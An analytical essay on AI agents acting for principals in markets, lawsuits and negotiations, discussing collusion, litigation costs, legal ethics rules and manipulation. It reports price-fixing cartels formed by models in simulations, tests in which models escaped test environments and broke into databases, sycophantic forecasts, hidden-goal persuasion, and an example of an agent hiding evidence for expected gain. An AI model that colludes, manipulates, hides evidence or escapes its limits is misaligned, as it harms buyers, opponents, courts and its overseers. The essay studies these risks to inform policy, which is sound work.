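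Newer models still collude. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated business runs. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, had turned down a similar scheme as "risky and probably against the rules", though *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that it refused more because of the possible consequences than because the scheme was wrong. The cartels aren't always stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

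A bad price for the other side doesn't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI agents reach the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, and collusion is only one possible reason. In simulated electricity markets, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found one case of high prices in which no agent punished a competitor for undercutting. The likelier cause there was a power grid that gave some producers little competition. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't conclusive either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and found that the one whose written reasoning best matched its pricing still kept prices above the competitive level.

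### Who is responsible when nobody gave the order?

A principal who tells an agent to rig bids is guilty in the ordinary way. Responsibility is harder to assign if the principal asked only for a good price. American law on price-fixing and bid-rigging requires an agreement, which courts describe as a meeting of minds. Fish and colleagues imagine several merchants who each ask a chatbot whether it will collude, are told that it won't, and let it set their prices. Their customers overpay, although every merchant acted in good faith.

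In May 2026, Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, argued in the speech *Old Crime, New Code* that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", so a company can't escape liability by blaming its model. He still required an agreement among the competitors, and he said he was not previewing a theory for charging anyone. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* points out that courts have yet to test how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

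Glad's main example is two competitors who feed confidential data into the same model and follow its advice. Bidders could do this without meaning to. Suppose Nina and Tom use the same company's agent, which has both her limit of $100 and his of $90. It could truthfully advise Tom not to bid because he would lose. Tom would give up nothing by staying out, but the seller would get $50 instead of $90. On Glad's reasoning, much depends on whether Nina and Tom understood that each other's limits would affect the advice they received. A developer can avoid the question by keeping the two clients' information separate.

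*AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), notes that the main British ban on collusion also depends on an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA can investigate a whole market and remedy the effects of coordination without proving that anyone reached an understanding. It advises businesses to test how their pricing systems respond to different prompts and to include explicit instructions against collusion.

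It isn't clear how well such instructions work. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to them, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 agents from colluding took considerable effort. It proposes requiring models to pass a behavioural test before they can make market decisions.

When two agents learn to hold back without any agreement, the seller loses as much as if Nina had paid Tom, but neither bidder has acted in bad faith toward the seller. People in small markets also watch each other's prices and avoid undercutting, which is mostly legal. The seller has a better complaint against someone who knew what the agents would do and could have prevented it. That may well be a company that bids every week and sees its rivals' offers fall along with its own, or a developer whose tests show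 its agents holding back, but it will rarely be a person buying one camera. According to the law firm Bristows, competition authorities are increasingly asking whether such effects were foreseeable, and each published experiment makes it harder to claim that they weren't.

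## How hard may an agent fight a lawsuit or complaint?

A defendant can't walk away from a lawsuit the way a bidder can leave an auction or a car buyer can refuse an offer. Defendants who ignore a claim usually lose by default, so even keeping what they already have costs money. A seller's agent can justify the $7,600 sale by pointing out that the buyer accepted the price, but a plaintiff's agent can't justify its conduct that way, because the defendant never agreed to take part in the lawsuit.

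Unless the two sides settle, a third party, such as a judge or a parking appeals official, decides the result, and should do so according to the facts and the law. The argument that partisan advocacy helps find the truth therefore applies here. But fighting a lawsuit also uses up part of what is at stake, because both sides pay for legal work and much of it only cancels out the other side's. In the car sale, by contrast, a stronger agent only changed how the two sides divided the $2,000 surplus when the sale went through.

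### When legal work gets cheaper

Suppose a homeowner and a builder both claim $40,000 that a bank is holding until their dispute over a renovation is settled. Economists treat such a dispute as a *contest*, in which each side pays for effort, such as research and drafting, to improve its chance of winning. In the simplest version, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If the homeowner does *x* units of work and the builder does *y*, the homeowner wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Katz derives this formula in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* for a case in which neither side starts with the better argument.

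If a unit of work costs the homeowner *c* dollars, the homeowner's average result is

40,000 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*.

The homeowner should keep adding work until the next unit gains no more than it costs, which happens when

40,000 × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*.

The builder's condition is the same with *x* and *y* exchanged. If a unit of work costs each side $1, both do the same amount, so the condition becomes 40,000/(4*x*) = 1 and each side spends $10,000. The table shows what happens when one or both sides get an agent that halves the cost of a unit.

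| Who has the cheaper agent | Each side's spending | Homeowner's chance of winning | Homeowner's average result | Builder's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10,000 | 1/2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $10,000 | 1/2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Homeowner only | $8,889 | 2/3 | $17,778 | $4,444 |

If each side in a lawsuit spends $10,000 and the cost of legal work halves, each does twice as much work for the same money. Neither gains anything, and the judge has twice as much to read. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan expect something similar from AI (*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, 2026), because a legal result often depends on how each side's work compares with the other's.

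If the homeowner's costs halve and the builder's don't, the homeowner does twice as much work as the builder and wins two-thirds of the time. Each side spends about $8,900, but the builder's average result falls by more than half. The builder can undo the loss by getting the same agent, which brings each side's spending back to $10,000. Each side therefore has a reason to upgrade, although neither ends up better off if both do.

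A cheaper agent can also hurt an opponent who never goes to trial. If neither side has the cheaper agent, each will reject a settlement worth less than $10,000, which is what it would get on average by fighting. If only the homeowner has one, the homeowner will reject anything below $17,778, while the builder will accept as little as $4,444. If they then settle and split the savings in legal costs equally, the homeowner gets $26,667 instead of $20,000, and the builder gets $6,667 less, even though the agent hasn't filed anything.

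Katz's model simplifies litigation by assuming that both sides care only about their average financial result, know how effort affects the outcome, and cannot influence how much effort the other makes. It also assumes that the amount at stake is fixed, lawyers do exactly what their clients want, and each side pays its own costs. Real courts may also respond to effort differently from the model's formula. *The interaction of emotions and cost shifting rules in civil litigation* (2022) notes that it is hard to tell which formula comes closest to reality. But Katz shows that cheaper work raises a side's chance of winning under a much wider range of formulas than the one used here.

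### A better case against a cheaper agent

The simple formula also leaves out which side is right. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) make success depend on the true degree of fault as well as on effort, and Katz's full model also includes the merits.

Suppose the homeowner has the better case, so that each unit of the homeowner's work counts double. If both sides pay the same per unit of work, they still do equal amounts, and the homeowner wins two-thirds of the time. If the builder then gets an agent that halves its cost per unit, the builder does twice as much work as the homeowner, and the homeowner's chance of winning drops to one half despite the better case.

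An agent can also correct an existing imbalance. Suppose the builder is a large company whose legal work has always cost half as much as the homeowner's. The homeowner starts with an even chance despite having the better case, and an agent that halves the homeowner's costs raises that chance to two-thirds. The builder loses an average of $6,667 of the disputed money as a result, but it had been winning that money because its legal work was cheaper, so the homeowner's agent does not seem to have wronged it.

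An agent that has heard only its principal's account can't easily tell which of these situations it is in. It can more easily follow the rules lawyers already have about claims, evidence and honesty.

### What the rules of litigation forbid

The American Bar Association's Model Rules hold lawyers to stricter standards in court than in negotiation. Rule 3.1 forbids lawyers to bring a claim or raise a defence without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. This standard is easy to meet, since lawyers may argue that a court should change the law and may bring a claim they expect to lose. A criminal defence lawyer may make the prosecution prove every part of its case.

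Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement to a judge or offer evidence they know is false. A lawyer who later learns that evidence they offered was false must correct it, if necessary by telling the court, even if this reveals a client's secret. Lawyers must also mention binding precedents that directly oppose their client's position if the other side has missed them. But they generally don't have to volunteer damaging facts unless the other side is absent from the hearing. Unlike an opponent in a negotiation, who expects some exaggeration, a judge must be able to rely on what lawyers say.

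Rule 3.4 protects the opponent by forbidding lawyers to unlawfully hide or destroy evidence, help witnesses lie, or make frivolous demands for documents. Lawyers must also make a reasonable effort to answer proper demands. For example, a builder's lawyer usually needn't volunteer a photograph showing that the builder laid a foundation badly, but can't withhold it if the homeowner properly asks for photographs of the foundation.

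*Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, the 1962 case about the young man with a swollen artery, shows how much can depend on whether one side asks the other for information. Spaulding's lawyers could have requested the defence doctor's report before they settled, but didn't. The trial judge thought the defence lawyers could stay silent about it while the two sides were opponents, but no longer considered them opponents once both were asking the court to approve the settlement.

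An AI agent reviewing medical records for an insurer could easily find a condition like Spaulding's. If the agent is meant to be "harmless", it shouldn't prepare the settlement and say nothing just because nobody asked. Silence might save the insurer some money, but the injured person could die. The agent could tell its principal what it had found and refuse to continue until someone warned the injured person. Refusing would go further than the lawyers' rules require, but the agent could still dispute who caused the crash.

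The Model Rules bind lawyers, so they don't apply to a homeowner who goes to court with only an AI agent. But Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs a document filed in a federal civil case, with or without a lawyer. By signing, they vouch that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the document has no improper purpose, such as harassment or needlessly raising the other side's costs. A judge can penalise someone who breaks this rule, although courts make allowances for people without lawyers. The homeowner is therefore responsible for checking what the agent has written, even if they chose the agent because they couldn't do the legal work themselves.

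Professionals also fail to check their filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case after finding inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. An invented precedent harms an opponent even if the judge never believes it, because the opponent's lawyers have to spend time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

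### More people in court

For about two decades, people without lawyers were involved in roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly, and the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed about the same.

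The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is to set out the facts clearly. Patent cases, which need specialist knowledge throughout, hardly increased. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to the tools at about the same time. But when they ran an AI-text detector on random samples of complaints, including lawyers' complaints, it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

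Each case also generates more work. The average number of docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in cases where at least one party had no lawyer, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had lawyers. Cases took no longer to finish, and the mix of outcomes changed little. This pattern resembles the contest in which both sides' costs halve, and Shah and Levy warn of a possible arms race. But the two increases come from different sets of cases, so they don't show that opponents are responding to each other.

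Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time in federal court between 1998 and 2017, according to a University of Chicago Law School study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. AI doesn't seem to have improved their odds since. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used writing style to identify complaints that were probably AI-drafted. Those written without a court's standard form cited more law than similar complaints, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and there was no sign that they won more often.

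The two studies differ less than they seem to. Only a minority of complaints are flagged as AI-written, so a gap of this size would raise the overall dismissal rate by only one or two percentage points, which is easy to miss in Shah and Levy's totals. AI may encourage people to bring weaker claims, and people who carefully rewrite an AI draft may avoid being flagged, so the gap doesn't show that using AI weakens a given claim.

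Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to remedies, meaning the ability to get something from a court. More filings can still mean more remedies in total. Shah and Levy counted settlements in cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days. There were about 390 a quarter before AI tools became common and more than 900 by spring 2025. Some of the people who filed these cases probably had good claims that they would otherwise have dropped. Some defendants may have paid because settling was cheaper than replying.

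### Unanswered claims and refused bills

The argument for AI agents is strongest where one side would otherwise not fight. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of people sued over debts in the United States lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a form with boxes to tick, but one of the boxes concerns "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. An agent that explains the word and helps someone file the form on time prevents the debt collector from winning by default, which the collector has no right to do if the person doesn't owe the money.

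Appeals against insurance decisions have similar economics. Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay a $1,200 bill, and the patient would have a 40% chance of winning an appeal that takes eight hours. The appeal is worth $480 on average, or $60 an hour, and someone who is ill may reasonably give up. If an agent reduces the work to half an hour, almost anyone would appeal. The insurer would no longer save money from patients giving up, but if a refusal was correct, the insurer should have to pay only for the reviewer's time in a proper review.

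Insurers can also use software. A system that refuses doubtful bills in seconds could produce thousands of refusals, and patients' agents could appeal them all. If the insurer had to pay for each review and each wrong refusal, it would have a reason to decide more carefully at the start. But if it could automate the reviews too, it might refuse patients a second time just as carelessly.

AI also changes which claims insurers face. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports that law firms representing injured people use AI to find the cases most likely to win large jury awards. It also reports that premiums for US commercial vehicle liability insurance rose by 12.3% in 2024, to just over $43 billion. Premiums can rise for many reasons, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of AI. But insurers can pass their losses on to customers who had no part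 in the dispute.

### When both sides expect to win

Most disputes end in a settlement, which saves both sides the cost of fighting on, but bad advice can prevent one. Suppose the homeowner and the builder are fighting over the $40,000 the bank is holding, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. If each thinks they have an even chance of winning, each expects to end up with $10,000 from a trial, so both would do better to settle for $20,000 each. But if each side's AI adviser puts its client's chance at 80%, each expects $22,000 after costs and rejects any settlement that gives it less. No division of the $40,000 satisfies both. In this example, settlement becomes impossible once both sides put their chances above 75%.

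Two copies of the same model could advise opposite sides of a dispute. Language models tend to agree with what a user already believes, which researchers call *sycophancy*, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that this may lead people to file weak claims. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports lawyers' complaints that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant case law, and makes them doubt their own lawyers. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes an Ontario employment lawyer whose clients, after using AI, wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or colleagues.

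These are the impressions of lawyers, who may dislike having their advice questioned. A client who decides after consulting an AI that a proposed settlement is too low may also be right. Still, a flattering adviser can harm both sides even if it never communicates with the opponent. If the homeowner turns down $20,000 because of an inflated forecast and the case goes to trial, both lose $10,000 on average. An honest estimate of the principal's chances would protect the opponent without harming the principal.

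### Access to justice and the cost of answering

An agent may lower its own side's legal costs without lowering its opponent's. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose by 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Suppose an agent can draft a complaint for $5, and the employer must spend $3,000 on legal work to get it dismissed. An employer that considers only this case would pay up to $3,000 to settle even a worthless claim. A plaintiff could exploit this repeatedly, although an employer that always fought would discourage others from trying.

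Lawyers did much the same when documents became digital. During *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, one side can demand far too many documents and the other can bury the useful ones among thousands. Curl and colleagues describe lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to read. Computers made documents easier to search, but also gave lawyers many more to demand and search. Among large American companies with major lawsuits, average litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues caution that the evidence isn't good enough to say how much of this rise was caused by digitisation.

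The burden on courts is harder to relieve, because only Congress can create federal judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to lower courts or letting judges use AI. Abramowicz (2026) argues that procedure already depends on what legal work costs, and that courts should say so openly. If the work became cheaper, judges could let more cases go to a full trial. That would help people whose good claims now end early because trials are expensive, but judges would still need time to hear those claims.

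None of this justifies a general ban on AI help for people without lawyers. Under a ban, companies with legal departments would keep their advantage, and many people with good claims would again have no help. Under a narrower limit, an agent may make its opponent answer a well-founded claim, however expensive the answer is, but it shouldn't file something *because* answering is expensive, which Dare would call hyper-zeal.

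An agent could apply this limit before it files anything by checking that each citation exists, asking the homeowner for evidence that the work was faulty, and explaining how likely the claim is to succeed. If the homeowner has no evidence and says the builder will probably pay to avoid the trouble, the agent should refuse to file. If the evidence is thin but real, the agent can file the claim and argue it fully.

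### Will an agent keep to the rules?

These limits help only if agents follow them. The philosopher Tom Sorell and two colleagues argue in *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026) that developers of general models have put too little weight on models following rules while completing a user's task. They cite tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into databases, and ask what this means for legal practice.

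The first example is more reassuring. Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who handles company acquisitions, says that a buyer's lawyers demanded new terms the night before a deal was to close. Within minutes, Claude found that two of the demands contradicted facts the buyer had already confirmed, and that another would weaken the buyer's own protection. Claude fought about as hard as an agent can in a negotiation, and it broke no rule. But it was drafting for a lawyer who would review its work, and a homeowner who lets an agent file documents directly has no such check.

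An agent trained to win may treat a penalty as just another cost. Suppose the builder has an even chance of winning a case worth $40,000 to it, and illegally hiding the photograph of the foundation would raise that chance to 70% if the judge doesn't find out. There is a 10% risk that the judge does find out, fines the builder $10,000 and rules for the homeowner. Hiding the photograph therefore gives the builder a 63% chance of winning, worth $25,200, minus $1,000 for the average fine. The resulting $24,200 is more than the $20,000 it would expect from handing the photograph over. An agent that only compares these figures will hide the photograph, so a developer has to make the rule against hiding evidence a limit on what the agent may do, even when breaking it has the higher expected value.

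A ban on hiding evidence is fairly easy to write as an instruction, but a ban on filing for an "improper purpose" is harder because the purpose is the principal's, and the principal may not reveal it. If a builder asks its agent to demand ten years of the homeowner's bank statements, the agent can ask which disputed fact they would help settle. A dispute over whether the homeowner paid an earlier instalment would justify asking for a few months of statements. If the builder can't name a disputed fact that the other statements would help settle, the agent has good reason to leave them out of the demand.

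## Does a large gap in skill change what is permitted?

Rules that allow hard bargaining usually assume that both sides can protect their own interests. But a car buyer may buy a vehicle once in ten years and answer messages during a lunch break. The seller's AI agent never gets tired and can check every recent sale, so it could out-negotiate this buyer without saying anything false. The law has long dealt with similar mismatches between people, and several of its rules require more than honesty from the stronger side.

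### Opponents without a lawyer

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.3 applies when a lawyer deals with someone who has no lawyer. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's version, *Dealing with Unrepresented Person* (1985), the lawyer may not state or imply that the lawyer is disinterested, and must try to correct any misunderstanding the person has about the lawyer's role. If their interests may conflict, the only legal advice the lawyer may give is to find a lawyer. The lawyer may still negotiate and state the client's terms.

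The Idaho Supreme Court's *Hopkins v. Troutner* (2000) shows that an honest answer to an opponent without a lawyer can lead a court to undo a settlement. Joseph Hopkins had sued a man for abusing him as a child, and his lawyers had withdrawn. He phoned the defence lawyer and asked what the case was worth. The lawyer gave his opinion, $3,000 to $4,000, and Hopkins settled for $5,500. The trial judge called the lawyer honest but undid the settlement because the lawyer should have expected Hopkins to rely on the answer as advice. The lawyer could have told Hopkins to form his own opinion and said that the defendant would pay only $3,000 or $4,000.

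The Supreme Court upheld the decision. The dissenting judge objected that Hopkins had demanded more than the lawyer's figure, so he hadn't relied on it. The judge also objected that nobody had shown the settlement was too low. The majority's distinction is still useful for software, because people are used to asking chatbots for advice. If the car's buyer asks what the car is worth, the seller's agent can reply that the seller is asking $7,600 and that the buyer should check prices elsewhere. "It's worth $7,600" might be an honest opinion, but the buyer could mistake it for neutral advice.

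Solicitors in England and Wales have a broader rule against "taking unfair advantage of clients or others". In its guidance *Conduct in disputes*, their regulator, the SRA, asks them to take special care with opponents who are vulnerable or have no lawyer. It warns against setting these opponents artificially short deadlines or intimidating them with legalistic letters.

In 2020, the solicitor Joel Woolf was trying to end an 82-year-old farmer's protected tenancy. The farmer had a month to challenge each notice to quit. Woolf sent him two almost identical letters, one by ordinary post and one by special delivery, and wrote that he was using both methods "out of an abundance of caution". Each letter contained two notices, but only one notice was in both, so there were three in total. The farmer's son thought the letters were duplicates and forwarded one set to the family's lawyers, who didn't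 learn of the third notice until the deadline had passed.

According to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd and Joel Woolf* (2023), Woolf, a solicitor, admitted taking unfair advantage and acting without integrity, and the tribunal suspended him for a year. It did not find him dishonest because it accepted that he thought he was following standard practice in agricultural law. Legal Futures' *SDT “went easy” on solicitor who tried to trick farmer* reports that Richard Moorhead, a law professor, criticised this finding because Woolf had told his own client that the tactic was "sharp practice". Woolf had counted on the farmer not reading carefully. An agent could do the same by putting an extra charge in an attachment after noticing that the buyer never opened them.

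Being more skilled than an opponent doesn't by itself break the English rule. Guidance described in Legal Futures' *Lawyers urged to play it cool with litigants in person* allows lawyers to use law and procedure effectively against people who represent themselves. Strong letters can also be acceptable. In January 2026, the High Court overturned a £50,000 fine against a solicitor who had labelled as confidential an email to his client's critic. Nash explains in *Hurst v SRA* that the tribunal should have asked whether the label was arguable, not whether it was correct.

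### Pressure and one-sided terms

Contract law sometimes protects people from pressure even when nobody has lied to them. In June 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. Odorizzi said that after he had gone 40 hours without sleep, his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment and urged him to resign immediately. They told him there was no time to see a lawyer, and if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned. A court dismissed the charges the next month, but the district wouldn't take him back.

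In the California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges found no fraud or duress in this account, but they let him sue to cancel the resignation for *undue influence*. They defined this as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and listed seven warning signs:

- an unusual or inappropriate time
- an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
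- extreme warnings about delay
- several persuaders working on one person
- no independent adviser for that person
- claims that there is no time to consult one

The district could have avoided the problem by calling Odorizzi to an office during working hours a day or two later, explaining his options and letting him get advice overnight. It could still have sought the same resignation for the same reasons.

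The court thought that undue influence could come from a persuader's unusual strength as well as the other person's weakness, although few cases had been decided on the basis of strength. An AI agent could therefore put undue pressure on an ordinary, alert buyer. An agent selling a car would show several of the signs if it messaged at 1 a.m., warned that the car would be gone by breakfast and insisted there was no time to ask a mechanic. But the court would not cancel the sale of a dress because the shopper regretted buying it after a skilful sales pitch.

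Under the doctrine of *unconscionability*, courts also consider the terms of the deal. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned $400 to $600 a week. Uber's standard contract, which he accepted by clicking "I agree" twice, required him to take disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands, where the up-front fees were about US$14,500. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this clause was unconscionable and therefore invalid. One judge agreed that it was invalid, but because it denied Heller access to justice, and another would have respected the agreement.

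Girgis (2020) explains that the Canadian test requires both unequal bargaining power and a bargain that unduly favours the stronger side or hurts the weaker one. The unfairness doesn't have to be gross. The inequality can arise because only one side understands the terms, according to *Unconscionable* (2020). The buyer who pays $7,600 for the car would probably lose under this test if similar cars sell for $7,500. A buyer who couldn't follow the contract and agreed to a $2,000 "handling fee" would have a better case.

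Inequality alone does not change what is permitted. It would be a poor standard because most people who buy from a company know less than the company does. In *Prior Posts*, the teacher of a University of Miami contracts course calls one judge's test for duress "hopelessly overbroad" because it relied on economic disparity and unequal footing.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from *rational persuasion*, which offers people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them decide. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The paper counts this as *process harm* even when the manipulation fails. Manipulation also causes *outcome harm* if it changes what someone believes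 or does in a way that harms them. On this account, an agent that frightens a buyer into paying a good price has still done process harm.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an AI system covertly steers someone towards an objective hidden from them. That definition covers a shopping assistant that secretly promotes a sponsor's products. It misses much of what can go wrong between open opponents, because a buyer already knows the seller's agent wants a high price, just as Odorizzi knew exactly what his visitors wanted.

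One practical test of a negotiating agent's tactic is whether it would still work if the buyer understood what the agent was doing. Patience passes, because a buyer who knows that the agent can wait a week still has to decide whether to wait too. Better preparation also passes, because similar sales are still evidence after the agent explains how it found them. An invented deadline fails, and a true statement can fail too. Suppose a car buyer mentions a sick child, and the agent keeps describing a night when the family needs a hospital and has no car. The danger may be real, but the agent is using it to stop the buyer from comparing prices.

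High opening prices are harder to classify. People tend to settle too close to the first number they hear, a bias called *anchoring*, and knowing about it doesn't make them immune. Opening at $9,000 may therefore work partly through a bias, although it is a familiar move that the buyer can answer with a low offer. It is more objectionable for an agent to infer from a buyer's messages that large numbers confuse them, and to choose its opening price for that reason.

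Flattery, urgency and selective facts can manipulate people even when they notice them. *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* criticises recent ethical guidelines for AI negotiators for focusing on subliminal influence, because the experimental evidence that it works is weak.

### What happens when people face AI agents

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one task, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read cards favouring one of the funds, and others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one. The model changed people's choices more often than the cards did. It also did better on most measures in conversations about public policy, but its results on health supplements were mixed.

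In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers told it to and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they persuaded people. A ban on manipulative cues would therefore leave much of an agent's influence intact, at least in this setting.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine, with sponsored books near the top, chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. Those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias. The experiment shows the danger in misunderstanding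 whose side an agent is on, but it can't show how much a car buyer would lose, because the books were free and nobody haggled.

Older language models had no clear advantage over people at bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people trading chips achieved 54% to 69% of the greatest possible joint gain, much like groups of GPT-4o agents. Purpose-built agents that calculated probabilities reached 74% to 80%. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled with a language model over a used Audi, and one used a prompt to try to trick the model into lowering the price. Current agents are much stronger, but the side using one can still be the weaker side.

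### Should a stronger agent hold back?

The best reason for restraint is that many permitted tactics are fair only because the other side can respond to them. An experienced negotiator ignores an exaggerated opening price and asks for time. If a car buyer can't do this, an agent selling the car may be profiting from the buyer's confusion rather than from anything about the car or the market.

A principal can reply that an agent that holds back isn't doing its job. This is a strong objection to having the agent accept $7,000 when it could get $7,600, but a weak one to forbidding it to frighten the buyer, since the seller can still benefit from the agent's research and patience. People don't seem to hold software to a looser standard than humans. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants considered an equal split of a sum of money most appropriate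 whether a person or a language model acted for someone. But the study's games had no seller who already owned the thing at stake, so they don't show that people expect equal splits in haggling.

The principal may also be the weaker side. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviews Zach Shefska, who points out that a dealership negotiates every day while most people rarely buy a car. Shefska has a commercial interest because he runs CarEdge, which offers AI negotiation to car buyers, but the imbalance is real. An agent that went easy on every human opponent would help the dealership's sales staff keep their advantage.

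An agent often can't tell how capable its opponent is, either. Short, hesitant messages might come from a nervous first-time buyer or from another agent pretending to be one. If the seller's agent took $400 off for anyone who seemed confused, buyers' agents would soon learn to seem confused. Rules about conduct avoid this problem because the agent can apply them to everyone. Telling even an expert whom the agent represents has almost no downside. The agent can reserve extra care, such as pausing the negotiation, for when there is clear evidence that the buyer needs it, as when they say they are ill or ask the agent what to do.

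### When one model represents both sides

Using the same model for both sides removes the difference in ability, but it doesn't guarantee an even split. Liang and Xu found that some models do better as buyers than as sellers. One principal may also be more patient or give better instructions.

A single agent acting for both sides is more worrying. Legal Futures' *Fine for solicitor who acted on both sides* describes an English solicitor who handled both sides of a house sale between a 78-year-old woman and her 34-year-old partner. She had bought the house for £238,500 and sold it to him for £70,000. The High Court later set the sale aside for undue influence, and the disciplinary tribunal fined the solicitor for acting despite a clear conflict of interest.

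Two copies of a model with separate instructions and memories are more like two lawyers with the same training, because the buyer's copy can still tell the buyer to refuse. But if one agent served both sides of the car sale in a single conversation, it would know that the seller would accept as little as $6,000 and the buyer would pay as much as $8,000. It would decide how to divide the $2,000 difference when it proposed a price. It could do that as a mediator if both sides understood and agreed, but it couldn't bargain as hard as possible for either.

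### Four ways to protect the buyer

Suppose the seller's agent would get $7,600 from a buyer who has no help, similar cars sell for $7,300, and an equally good agent for the buyer would bring the price down to $7,000. Suppose also that a buyer who is allowed to cancel has a 10% chance of doing so, and that the seller would then have to accept $6,500 from somebody else.

| Remedy | Average cost to the seller | Whom it protects |
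|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that an AI is negotiating | Almost nothing, unless the buyer leaves | Buyers who know how to respond |
| Offering the buyer an agent | $600, plus any cost of the agent | Buyers who accept a capable and loyal agent |
| Time to reconsider | $110 | Rushed buyers who can seek advice or another car |
| A cap at the going rate | $300 | Buyers who would otherwise overpay, even if they don't notice |

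Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to adopt, but it may do little by itself. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who chose sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling people that they face a machine can also change how they compete. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that people competing for a prize held back against an opponent labelled an optimising machine. Holding back can save money in a bidding contest, but an intimidated car buyer might give in sooner. Disclosure would be more useful if it also told buyers that the agent works for the seller and can't advise them.

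Giving the buyer their own agent does more to close the gap, if the agent is good. A poor agent could give the buyer false confidence, since people in Project Deal didn't notice what their weaker agents cost them. The buyer would also have reason to distrust an agent supplied by the seller, so it may be better for the seller to accept one the buyer chooses. Shefska argues that a dealer who gives written prices to human shoppers should need a compelling reason to refuse them to a shopper's authorised agent. A smaller step would be software that warns people about manipulative messages but leaves the bargaining to them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) sets out an experiment to test whether such warnings change people's decisions.

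Time to reconsider works best against false urgency. The buyer could show the contract to a friend, or find a similar car for $7,300 and save $300. It helps less if the agent has already convinced the buyer. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. When participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. A right to cancel also lets a shrewd buyer hold the car while looking for a better deal, which could be costly for the seller if they have to leave on Friday.

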